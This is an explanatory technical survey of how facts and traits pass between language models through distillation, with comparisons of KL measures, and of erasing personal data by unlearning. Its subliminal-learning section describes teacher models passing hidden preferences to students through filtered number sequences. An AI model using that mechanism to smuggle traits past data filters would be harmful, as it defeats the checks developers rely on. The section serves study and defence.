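For a handful of new facts, putting a document in the prompt works better than updating the weights. On questions that required using a fact, O'Neill and colleagues' model got about 46% right from its weights alone after twenty updates, and 77% right when the researchers also put the fact back into its prompt. This comparison somewhat favours documents, because the researchers always supplied exactly the right statement, while a real system has to find it first.

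The main reason to prefer training is that a search can miss relevant facts. A search system can find a product's manual when a customer names the product, but it is less likely to find a little-known safety warning if nothing in the question points to it. A model that has learned the warning might make the connection. Training also makes sense when nearly every request draws on the same large body of stable knowledge, which would be slow and expensive to include each time, or when the model has to run on a device with little room for long prompts.

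In those cases it is safer to collect the facts and train on them together than to add them one by one. It also helps to use varied texts for each fact and to check that the model can still answer questions it could answer before. Prices, office-holders and personal details are better kept in documents because they change often. A company can delete a document, but training a model on a new price may leave the old one in its weights.

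## Random lookup tables and OLMo 2: whether distillation passes on facts

Companies often make a small model by distilling a larger one. Even if the small model writes and reasons much like its teacher, it may not have learned the same facts. Two experiments from the autumn of 2026 measured reasoning and factual recall separately. In both, distillation improved reasoning but often helped recall much less, and the results suggest a different cause in each experiment.

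### Whose text and whose probabilities

In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it like any other text. At each position, the student learns only which token the teacher chose. The teacher's probabilities contain more information. In *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a teacher that rates a picture as 72% cat, 20% fox, 6% dog and 2% rabbit. The label "cat" alone wouldn't show that the animal looks more like a fox than a dog. Researchers call these probabilities soft labels, and a student can learn to match them at every token of a text.

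After training, a student model has to continue from its own earlier output, including its mistakes. On-policy distillation therefore trains the student on text it generates itself, and the teacher provides its next-token probabilities at each point. If the student gets a step of a calculation wrong, it learns how the teacher would continue after that error, as Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*.

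To match probabilities, training needs a measure of how far apart they are. If T(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and S(a) is the student's, the two common choices are

forward KL = Σ T(a) ln(T(a) / S(a))

reverse KL = Σ S(a) ln(S(a) / T(a))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both sums are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalizes the student for giving too little probability to any token that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so it penalizes the student for favouring tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. As *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) points out, reverse KL doesn't account for good options that the student never produces. On-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL.

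### A digit the student finds unlikely

Suppose the next token is one of ten digits. The teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.99, the student gives it 0.001, and both spread the rest evenly over the other nine. Training changes the student's score for each digit (the logit) in the direction opposite to the gradient, so a negative gradient raises the score. The gradients for digit a are

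forward KL: S(a) − T(a)

reverse KL: S(a) × [ln(S(a) / T(a)) − R]

where R is the total reverse KL. Forward KL gives 0.001 − 0.99 = −0.989. For reverse KL, the logarithm is −6.90 and R is 4.59, so the bracket is −11.49, but multiplying by 0.001 leaves only about −0.011. The push towards the right digit is 86 times weaker.

The student's loss under reverse KL is still large. But nearly all of it comes from nine wrong digits that are equally bad, and lowering one of them helps only if the probability goes to the right digit, which the student hardly considers. The problem is much smaller if the student is merely undecided:

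| Student's probability for the right digit | Forward KL gradient | Reverse KL gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.89 | −0.61 |
| 0.01 | −0.98 | −0.09 |
| 0.001 | −0.989 | −0.011 |

### Tables as facts, trees as skills

In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested what passes from teacher to student, using 25 random lookup tables as the facts. Each table gives an output digit for every pair of input digits. A query applies one table to two four-digit numbers, one position at a time. For example, table 3 turns 1234 and 5678 into 9025. Because the tables are random, a model can answer only if it has memorised the entries.

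The skill was to combine queries in the right order. In a chain such as ((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d, each step uses the result of the previous one. In a tree such as (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d), the model has to work out c ∘ d and then go back to the result of a ∘ b. The test problems had seven operations, and the models wrote out every step.

Tang and Yang made the starting student by teaching a model 20 tables and how to work through chains. They then trained copies of it further to make teachers, one that also knew the other five tables and one that could also solve trees. Each teacher was therefore the same size as the student, and the researchers knew exactly what it could add. As a control, they used the unchanged student as its own teacher. They repeated this with four models of 0.6 to 7 billion weights from the Qwen3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 3 families.

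After on-policy distillation with reverse KL, students of the tree teacher solved 79.10% of trees whose shapes were absent from every model's training data, compared with 0.72% for the control. Students of the fact teacher correctly answered 13.12% of single queries about the five new tables, compared with 0.03% for the control. They scored 0.54% on chains in which every step used a new table.

Neither too little exposure nor too little capacity explains the poor result on facts. Judging by the size of the training set, each new table entry appeared about 1,300 times. All 500 entries together contain about 1,700 bits, which would fit in fewer than a thousand weights at the capacity found in the biography experiments.

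But the paper's title goes too far. A query counts as right only if all four digits are right. If errors in the four positions were independent, a score of 13% would mean that the students got about 60% of the digits right, compared with 10% from guessing. In one of Tang and Yang's examples, the student wrote 0135 instead of 8135. The students had apparently learned a good part of the new tables, but a single gap could make the answer to a chained query wrong.

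The students also seem to have been confident in their errors. When each student could try a query 32 times with random sampling, the share of queries with at least one right answer rose only from 13.12% to 15.74%. Students that spread their probability over digits they couldn't tell apart, as Tang and Yang describe them, would have given the right answer far more often.

Reverse KL could produce this confidence by itself. Suppose a student can't yet distinguish some entries of a table, and the answer is 3 for 60% of them and 8 for the other 40%. With the teacher from the digit example, forward KL is lowest when the student makes 3 one and a half times as likely as 8, while reverse KL is lowest when it makes 3 about four times as likely. A more confident teacher would increase that second ratio. Once the student gives 8 a low probability, reverse KL does little to help it learn which entries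 have 8 as their answer.

### Changing the measure

Tang and Yang then varied the direction of KL and the source of the text separately. When students learned from their own text, switching to forward KL raised the score on single queries from 10.95% to 54.10% for Qwen3-4B and from 32.95% to 94.10% for Gemma 2. Forward KL on the teacher's text gave almost the same scores, 54.05% and 93.00%. The source of the text hardly mattered for facts, but students usually did better on trees after training on their own text.

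They also tried methods that combine both directions. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, with students writing the text:

| Measure | New facts, single queries | Unseen trees |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 10.9% | 76.8% |
| Forward KL | 54.1% | 76.4% |
| Entropy-aware mixture (EOPD) | 13.7% | 78.7% |
| Mixture weighted for each possible token (ToDi) | 64.3% | 86.4% |

The entropy-aware method adds forward KL only where the teacher's predictions have high entropy. The fact teacher's predictions had low entropy on its tables, so the method added little forward KL where the student needed it. Forward KL barely reduced performance on trees, so this test did not require choosing between facts and skills.

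All of these runs used a learning rate about 33 times lower than the one at which the teachers had learned the same tables almost perfectly, and Tang and Yang used only one random seed. Longer or stronger training might have narrowed the gap. Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) also say in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* that the weak gradient limits how fast a student learns, not what it could eventually learn.

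Cho and colleagues gave a teacher model a document with 64 random codes and trained the same model to recall them without the document. With eight-digit codes, training with forward KL stopped improving within 100 steps, while training with reverse KL was still improving after 400. When they drew the codes from larger alphabets, each correct symbol was less likely at the start of training, and reverse KL increasingly failed.

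They also found that students learn long facts poorly from text they write themselves. If the code is ABCD and the student begins with X, the rest of that training example is about codes that begin with X. Even with forward KL, students that wrote their own training text failed on codes longer than a few dozen tokens, while students trained on the correct text learned them.

Cho and colleagues' remedy measures the forward KL at each token. Where it is large, the remedy makes the teacher more likely to choose the next token and shifts the loss from reverse towards forward KL. They tested this on biomedical articles, using a score from 0 to 1 that rewards ranking the right answer first. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.324 to 0.486. Before this training, the model scored 0.748 with the article in its prompt. A version that intervened strongly at fewer than 4% of tokens still reached 0.469,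 so most of the improvement came from a few places where the document supplied something the student couldn't guess.

Tang and Yang found that learning new tables changed the last quarter of Qwen3-4B's layers most, while learning trees changed the early and middle layers more. This resembles the late recall that Nief and colleagues found for invented films. But a large change to a layer's weights doesn't prove that the new facts depend on that layer.

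### Real facts, and a teacher that has read the article

Tang and Yang also tested on-policy distillation with reverse KL on real questions. One teacher had learned the answers to 809 questions about events of 2026, and another had learned competition mathematics from worked solutions. The student was Qwen3-4B:

| | Recent facts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 11.25% | 17.41% |
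| Fact teacher | 84.55% | 13.93% |
| Student of the fact teacher | 9.64% | 19.40% |
| Mathematics teacher | 12.24% | 43.78% |
| Student of the mathematics teacher | 10.75% | 23.88% |

The result for facts is clear, because the student was trained on the test questions themselves and learned nothing measurable. The result for mathematics is weaker than the one for trees. The student gained 6.47 points on 201 problems, which is 13 more right answers and closes only a quarter of the gap to the teacher.

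An earlier study seems to show the opposite. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B about natural disasters of 2025. Like O'Neill and colleagues, they distilled on the student's own answers, but the teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, had both the Wikipedia article and an answer to the question in its prompt. The student got 89% of test questions fully right, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed international aid in 2025, the scores were 98% and 80%.

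The direction of KL may explain much of the disagreement. Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method from reverse KL but report that forward KL worked best in practice. Their description of the training still gives the reverse formula, so it's unclear which direction produced the 89%. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the two directions for a similar method. On recent news, forward KL gave 38% and reverse KL 11%. On software tool use, where the model already had some ability, the gap was smaller, at 66% and 56%.

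Including the answer in the teacher's prompt also mattered. When the prompt contained only the article, Shenfeld and colleagues' student model scored 75%, lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Their method can put new facts into the weights, but it needs good answers as well as documents, and it took about four times as long as fine-tuning.

### When the teacher is unsure

Forward KL helps only if the teacher is confident of the right answer. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the teacher isn't confident. Mid-training is the stage after pre-training, when the model trains on a smaller body of carefully chosen text.

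Their students had 1 billion weights and belonged to OLMo 2, a family of open models. Some started from random weights and read 100 billion tokens. Others had already read 4 trillion tokens and now read 60 billion more. Both groups read the same mixture of web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, forum posts, mathematics and instructions, so a difference in data can't explain the results. The teachers were finished OLMo 2 chat models with 1, 7 or 13 billion weights. The loss was

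(1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × KL

The ordinary loss rewards predicting the token that actually comes next in the text, and α sets how much the teacher counts.

For students that started from scratch, a moderate amount of forward KL improved both reasoning and the recall of facts. In mid-training, distillation still improved reasoning, but every distilled student recalled fewer facts than one trained on the text alone, though they hadn't lost facts overall. On three sets of open questions, the average score rose from 27.2% before mid-training to 30.3% with ordinary training, but only to 29.0% with forward KL from the 7-billion-weight teacher. The teacher itself averaged 41.5%.

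He and colleagues explain this through the teacher's entropy, a measure of how unsure it is about the next token:

H = −Σ T(a) ln T(a)

In the digit example, the teacher that gives one digit a probability of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.08. If it gave all ten digits the same probability, its entropy would be 2.3. The OLMo 2 teachers usually had much lower entropy on mathematics and instructions than on web pages or encyclopedia articles.

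The researchers then sorted quiz facts into five equal groups by the teacher's entropy at the start of the answer, and tracked a student trained without a teacher. By the end of pre-training, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the lowest-entropy group but only 5% of those in the highest, probably because rare facts are hard for both models. Most of the facts still to be learned in mid-training were ones on which the teacher could give little help.

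An unsure teacher can weaken or even reverse the gradient that teaches the student a fact. Ordinary training pushes up the score of the right token with a strength of 1 − S, where S is the probability the student gives that token. Forward KL pushes with a strength of T − S, where T is the teacher's probability. If S is 0.2 and T is 0.3, the text pushes with 0.8 and the teacher with 0.1, so an equal mixture pushes with 0.45, a little over half as much as the text alone. If the student has already reached 0.4, the teacher's term pushes the score back down.

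For the facts with the highest entropy, He and colleagues measured a push about half as strong as usual when α was 0.5, as would be expected if the teacher's half of the loss contributed nothing. A student trained from scratch has more to gain, because it still has to learn the many facts that the teacher predicts with confidence.

With the lookup tables, the teacher had learned the answer but reverse KL hardly passed it on, so forward KL worked well. In mid-training, by contrast, the correct answer is in the text but not clearly in the teacher's probabilities, so the student needs to learn from the text.

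### Switch Distillation

Switch Distillation, the remedy from He and colleagues, ranks the tokens in a batch by the teacher's entropy. The student learns to match the teacher, using reverse KL, on the 20% of tokens with the lowest entropy, where the teacher is most certain. It learns the other 80% from the text alone.

These are the average scores with the 7-billion-weight teacher. Post-training is the later stage that turns the model into a chatbot, and it was the same for all the students:

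| Mid-training method | Reasoning | Recall | Reasoning after post-training | Recall after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 26.1 | 30.3 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| Forward KL | 36.1 | 29.0 | 45.7 | 27.4 |
| Reverse KL | 38.8 | 28.5 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| Switch Distillation | 44.7 | 29.3 | 50.6 | 28.2 |

The gain in reasoning is large, and the accompanying loss of about one point in recall disappears after post-training. Switch Distillation's small final lead in recall wasn't statistically significant on any of the three sets of questions. The student trained on text alone also lost nearly all its gain in recall during post-training, ending at 27.5% compared with 27.2% before mid-training. How a company turns a model into a chatbot may therefore affect the model's recall of facts as much as how it distils the model.

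The choice of tokens accounts for a good part of the gain. Picking the 20% at random lowered reasoning by 6.5 points and recall by 0.8. Switch Distillation also averages the two groups of tokens separately, so each distilled token counts four times as much as any other. Giving all tokens equal weight lowered reasoning by 5.4 points and raised recall by 1. Using forward instead of reverse KL lowered recall by only 0.2, because the model learned the uncertain tokens from the text in either case.

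The pattern also appeared in SmolLM2, another open model family, with a student of 360 million weights, though the results were noisier. Nobody has shown that it holds for much larger students.

### Choosing a small distilled model

Someone choosing a small model can't infer its knowledge from the name of its teacher, or even from some tests of knowledge. In He and colleagues' mid-training experiment, forward KL raised the score on MMLU's multiple-choice questions from 43.6% with training on text alone to 49.5%, but lowered the score on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer, from 56.7% to 53.9%. Someone who looked only at MMLU would have picked the model that recalled fewer facts. A better test is to ask the model open questions from the field where it will work, including obscure ones, without giving it documents.

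A small student can also store only a limited number of facts, however it is trained. Li found that models of a given size had improved at reasoning in recent years but not at recalling obscure facts. This pattern is consistent with widespread distillation, but Li's data don't show that distillation caused it.

The case for a distilled model is stronger for work with documents. DROP, one of He and colleagues' reasoning tests, gives the model a passage and asks questions that require combining details from it. After mid-training, the model scored 29.8% with text alone, 41.9% with forward KL and 49.6% with Switch Distillation. A company that builds an assistant for its own manuals may do well with a small distilled model and a good search system, as long as it doesn't expect the model to fill gaps in the manuals from memory.

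A company that distils its own model shouldn't assume that the strongest teacher is the best choice. In experiments by He and colleagues, student models usually did better with the 7-billion-weight teacher than with the larger one. Song and Zheng describe similar results in pre-training, where improving the teacher helps the student up to a point and then makes it worse. If the student has to learn new facts, the company should use forward KL or train on text that states those facts, and test recall separately from reasoning.

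Students can also pick up their teacher's mistakes. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, compared distilled students with models trained without a teacher, using small networks for images, sound and text. Where distillation clearly made a student more like its teacher, their agreement grew more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones. Part of the reason may be that the models trained without a teacher already agreed with it on most right answers, which left less room for agreement to grow. Checking a student on questions its teacher gets wrong is still worthwhile, but it won't find everything that passes between models, since a student can take on a teacher's preferences from seemingly unrelated data (see the next case). Incomplete transfer can also be useful, and some researchers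 distil a model specifically to leave knowledge behind (see the case on erasing facts).

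## Number sequences from a biased teacher: what passes through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained a second copy of the model on only those lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal more often. They called the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. The effect also matters for facts, because people who check a teacher model's text usually assume that a student model can learn only what the text contains.

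### From cats to numbers and back

The experiment has four steps, as Nief, Fu and colleagues describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026):

1. The teacher gets an instruction such as "You love cats" and a request to continue a list like 378, 232, 489 with more three-digit numbers.
2. A program throws out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
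4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, did this with a Qwen model and 100,000 answers per teacher. When asked which animal it loves, the original model named a cat 8% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher that loved cats, it did so 42% of the time. Numbers from a teacher that hated cats had almost the same effect (39%), so the numbers mainly passed on the topic of cats. The teacher's preference mattered more for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

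In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained control students on numbers from a model without the bias. These students didn't acquire the preference, so training on numbers alone doesn't cause it. The numbers also don't seem to encode the trait in a way that every model can read. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and other language models that examined the numbers couldn't identify the teacher's trait.

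### A small step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. If the teacher takes one small training step, and the student then takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs, the student's step can't point away from the teacher's, whatever data is used. The student therefore gets better at whatever the teacher learned, or at least no worse.

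A model with two weights, a and b, shows why. Both start at zero. The model's score for "owl" as its favourite animal is a, and its score for the number 087 is a + b. Training on owls raises the teacher's a to 1, which also raises its score for 087 to 1. The student is trained only on numbers. To match the teacher's score for 087, gradient descent raises the student's a and b equally until they add up to 1. Both end at 0.5, so the student's score for "owl" also rises to 0.5.

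In another model, the score for 087 might be b − a. Training on the same numbers would then move b to 0.5 and a to −0.5, and the score for "owl" would fall.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a larger example from Cloud and colleagues, a network that classifies handwritten digits. Besides its ten outputs for the digits, the network has extra outputs with no meaning. A student trained to match only the extra outputs, on artificial images, can learn to recognise digits without training on any images of them, because both kinds of output use the same earlier layers.

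The theorem doesn't establish how far the student model moves, and in practice students train for thousands of steps. It shows that shared starting weights make transfer possible, but not whether transfer can happen without them.

### Do the two models have to match?

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the teacher and student must share their starting weights. They think accidental connections in the weights link the animal to certain numbers, and only a student with the same connections can recover the animal from the numbers. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. If the link were meaningful (a cat lover might write more nines, because cats are said to have nine lives), the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the change in preference became 1.9 times as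 large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B.

This experiment is good evidence for accidental connections. But the teacher and student always had the same noise, so it can't show what happens when their weights differ.

Tang and colleagues tested that directly with small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They even had to train two of the models themselves, because released versions that supposedly had different starting weights turned out to have the same ones. They then trained thousands of students with various settings, and counted those that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did:

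| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among these (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
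| OLMo, different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance can't explain these results. In the fourth row, 5,010 students beat every control, while chance would rarely have produced more than 586. Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, although they helped a great deal in Pythia. Most students whose teacher was a different model showed no clear effect, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting text.

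Evidence from larger models is mixed on whether traits pass between different models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found no transfer of a letter-counting skill from a Qwen model to Nvidia's Nemotron, even though Nemotron could easily learn the skill directly. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits did pass between different models when the teacher answered questions on a broad range of subjects. Those answers may contain meaningful hints that lists of numbers lack. Transfer is mainly a concern when the teacher and student share a base model, but using different base models doesn't guarantee that traits won't pass.

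### Which numbers matter, and what the student learns

Most of a teacher's numbers contain no information about its favourite animal. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to "divergence tokens", where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. For example, a teacher that prefers cats and one that prefers owls might both continue a list with 412 and 533, but then one writes 654 and the other 087. Only the third number distinguishes the two teachers. When Schrodi and colleagues excluded divergence tokens from training, most of the effect disappeared.

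The order of the numbers matters more in some models than in others. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often each number occurred. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier researchers found that shuffling the numbers across answers removed most of the transfer in larger chat models.

Training on numbers can change a model's preferences even without a teacher. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) started from random numbers and estimated which ones would push a model away from a chosen animal. Leaving those out of the training changed the model's stated favourite. The numbers that worked best varied even between models trained with the same recipe, as one would expect if the connections between numbers and animals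 are accidental.

Divergence tokens show where the signal is but not how it becomes a preference. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed vector that changes a model's behaviour when added to the residual stream. They calculated the teacher's vector as the average difference between its activations with the cat instruction and with a neutral one. When they removed this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. When they removed the instruction and added only the vector, students acquired the preference. The student's activations also shifted in a direction similar to the teacher's vector, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the effect.

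This explains a good part of the effect in their models, but other results fit less well. Hadley and Gultepe found that students imitated a steering vector only if the teacher had been biased with one. For teachers biased with an instruction instead, they compared the students with a vector from a different prompt, which may explain some of the mismatch. But training a steering vector directly on those teachers' numbers also failed.

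Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a side effect of low-rank adapters, the form of fine-tuning described earlier. In one test, training raised the share of answers naming a wolf from 8.9% to 50.4% with an adapter of rank 32, but only to 10.3% with rank 512, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. They also swapped weights token by token, as in the study of invented films. Using the trained weights only at the word "Qwen" in the model's standard instruction reproduced most of the effect for cats and eagles. The student had apparently learned to add information about the animal when processing its own name.

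Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights, so "artifact" is too strong a word. But the transfer does seem to depend heavily on the model and the training settings.

### Would a fact travel the same way?

A love of cats can affect everything a model writes, while a fact about Angela Merkel should matter mainly when she comes up. The linear memory described earlier shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the teacher learns a new fact with value v under Merkel's key k, which adds v kᵀ to its weights. A list of numbers has another key, q, so the fact changes the teacher's output there by only (k · q) v. The student learns this small change under q. When someone then asks it about Merkel, the overlap between the keys shrinks the change a second time, so each training step moves her answer in proportion to

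(k · q)² v

The square is never negative, which agrees with the theorem, and for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions it is about 0.00025. This is a reason to expect weak transfer, but it doesn't prove that facts can't pass, because the effects of many inputs could add up and real keys aren't random.

In the nearest test with unrelated text, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher on 50,000 examples of an arbitrary function that turns four numbers into four others. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered ordinary requests. The researchers removed digits and words related to the task from both the text and the teacher's probabilities. A student trained on these probabilities explained 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. A student trained only on the words the teacher chose explained none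 of it, although it learned to answer with four numbers.

That is more than a preference, but it's unlike a set of separate facts. The test used inputs that the teacher hadn't seen either, so the student must have learned a rough version of a general rule. The same seems true of another of their experiments, in which a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. After training on number sequences alone, students did this for 23.5% of prompts with female names from the teacher's training, and never for male names. They also did it for 20.2% of prompts with new female names, so they hadn't just learned a list of names.

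### Memorised pairs in soft labels

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, did test separate associations. Their teacher, a version of GPT-2, memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each paired at random with one of 1,000 labels. The student learned from the teacher's soft labels for some of the sequences, and the researchers tested it on the others:

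| Share of sequences the student saw | Correct on the rest |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

Guessing would be correct about 0.1% of the time. No rule connects the sequences to their labels, so the student must have learned about the missing pairs from the teacher's probabilities for other pairs.

A linear teacher shows how this can happen. Suppose it has 1,600 weights and has memorised random yes-or-no labels for 2,000 inputs. Each exact score it gives is one equation in its weights, so a student that sees the scores for 1,600 inputs can solve for every weight and then answer the other 400 correctly. In a simulation of this case, recovery became almost perfect at about 1,600 inputs.

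The researchers used a high temperature in the GPT-2 experiment, dividing the teacher's scores by 20 before turning them into probabilities. Scores of 5, 3 and 2 then give 36%, 33% and 31% instead of 84%, 11% and 4%. This makes the student match small differences between unlikely answers, which contain much of the information about the other pairs. In a related experiment on addition, a very low temperature made the student's results independent of what the teacher had memorised.

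These students still trained on the same kind of sequence that appeared in the test, so their training data was more closely related to the test than numbers are to cats. Ordinary distillation also seems to pass on much less of what a teacher has memorised. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found 1,955 training examples that a teacher had memorised but a comparison model trained without a teacher had not. The distilled student had memorised only 18 of them.

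Nobody appears to have tested whether a natural fact, such as Merkel's mother tongue, can pass through text unrelated to it. As a first test, researchers could teach two copies of a model different casts for the same invented films, have each copy write number sequences, and train a fresh copy of the original model on each set. If each student then gave its own teacher's casts a higher probability than the other student did, the facts would have passed through the numbers.

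### What a filter can promise

Removing every statement of a fact from a teacher's text blocks the most obvious way for a student to learn it, but the student may still learn other things from the teacher. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that both the prompts and the model that writes the data affect which traits a student acquires.

If the student also sees the teacher's probabilities, filtering the text isn't enough to stop the transfer. Tang and colleagues removed all mentions of the target animal from the training text, but words related to it still appeared among the teacher's ten most likely tokens over a hundred times as often as among the original model's. Excluding animal names from these probabilities greatly reduced the transfer. Almost none remained between two Pythia models of different sizes, but some remained when teacher and student were the same model.

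Training on only the teacher's chosen tokens is safer than training on soft labels, but more data can make up for some of the lost information. In the French experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used 90,000 number sequences with soft labels and 4.5 million with chosen tokens only. With chosen tokens, the student gave French answers to up to 17% of the prompts with female names. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) describes the student's task as recovering the teacher's steering vector from noisy measurements, which would explain why more examples help.

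A company therefore also has to test the student. The best comparison is a second student trained on the same prompts, with answers from the teacher before it acquired the unwanted trait. The test should include the system prompt used in training. In the wolf experiment, the student named a wolf 50.4% of the time with that prompt but only 12.9% without any, so a test without it would have missed most of the effect. The test should also cover related traits. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that in 75.3% of their tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher with a preference for emerald could raise the student's score for green more than its score for emerald.

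## Erasing a fact about a person: removal and concealment

Suppose a man asks a company to delete his date of birth, because its chatbot gives the date to anyone who types his name. The company can delete the web pages and chat logs that contain the date, but it has already trained the model on them. Shi Zenglin, a computer scientist at Hefei University of Technology, explains in 王's *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (*China Science Daily*, 2026) that the link between a person and a birthday is part of the weights, so the model may give the same date in a new conversation. Training a new model for every request would cost far too much. The company could try to change the existing weights instead, but regulators and lawyers disagree about whether the weights contain the man's data.

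### Do weights contain personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models don't store personal data. Its reason, quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024), is that a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals". On this view, storing a model isn't in itself "processing" under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. People can still ask for a chatbot's inputs and outputs to be corrected or deleted, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*.

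This reason is hard to reconcile with the biography experiments. No single weight belongs to one person, but if a model can give someone's randomly chosen birth date when prompted with only their name, the date must come from the weights. *Language models with and without personal data*, an analysis by the law firm VISCHER, treats the prompt as the means of identifying someone. On this view, whether a model contains personal data depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt.

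The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, took a middle position in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. The opinion told regulators to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, as Varytimidou reports in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*. A model counts as anonymous if it is unlikely that anyone could identify the people in its training data or extract their data through queries, according to *European Data Protection Board adopts opinion on AI Models*. The opinion isn't binding, but regulators will probably follow it.

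Two courts considered a similar question about copyright in November 2025. In GEMA v OpenAI, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised in a model's weights count as copies. In Getty v Stability AI, the High Court in London held that an image model's weights weren't an infringing copy, because they didn't store the pictures. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because simple prompts had made the model in the Munich case output the lyrics, while the London case concerned another kind of model and a rule about importing and distributing infringing copies. Both were first-instance decisions, open to appeal, and neither was about personal data.

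If the legal test is whether someone can extract the date, the company needs to know whether anyone still can after it tries to delete the date.

### Gone, or only blocked

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge and keep the rest. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a researcher's look back at a study discussed below, describes unlearning's main appeal as saving computation while producing a model that nobody could distinguish from one that never saw the data.

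Most methods use a forget set, with the facts to lose, and a retain set, with knowledge to keep. One of the simplest, gradient difference, trains the model to minimise

−L(forget) + α L(retain)

where L is the ordinary loss and α sets how much the retain set counts. The minus sign reverses normal training, so the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. This part of the training has no natural end. The loss on the right date is 0.7 when the model gives it a probability of 50%, 4.6 at 1% and 9.2 at 0.01%, and it keeps rising after the model has stopped giving the date. That may be why some models produce nonsense after this kind of unlearning.

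Other methods act on the activations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes them in a random direction when the model reads text like the forget set, and keeps them close to their original values for other text. A third approach trains the model on wrong answers, and a fourth on refusals. Shi Zenglin's team trains one adapter to answer "I don't know" to questions about private facts and a second on facts the model should keep. The team then removes the changes in the first adapter that conflict most with the second.

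With any of these methods, the date may be gone from the weights, or the model may still hold it and merely no longer give it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the first outcome as

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the right answer, θ is the original weights, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about the other. The paper's example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the model has lost the answer, someone who studied its weights could do no better than guess at random. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

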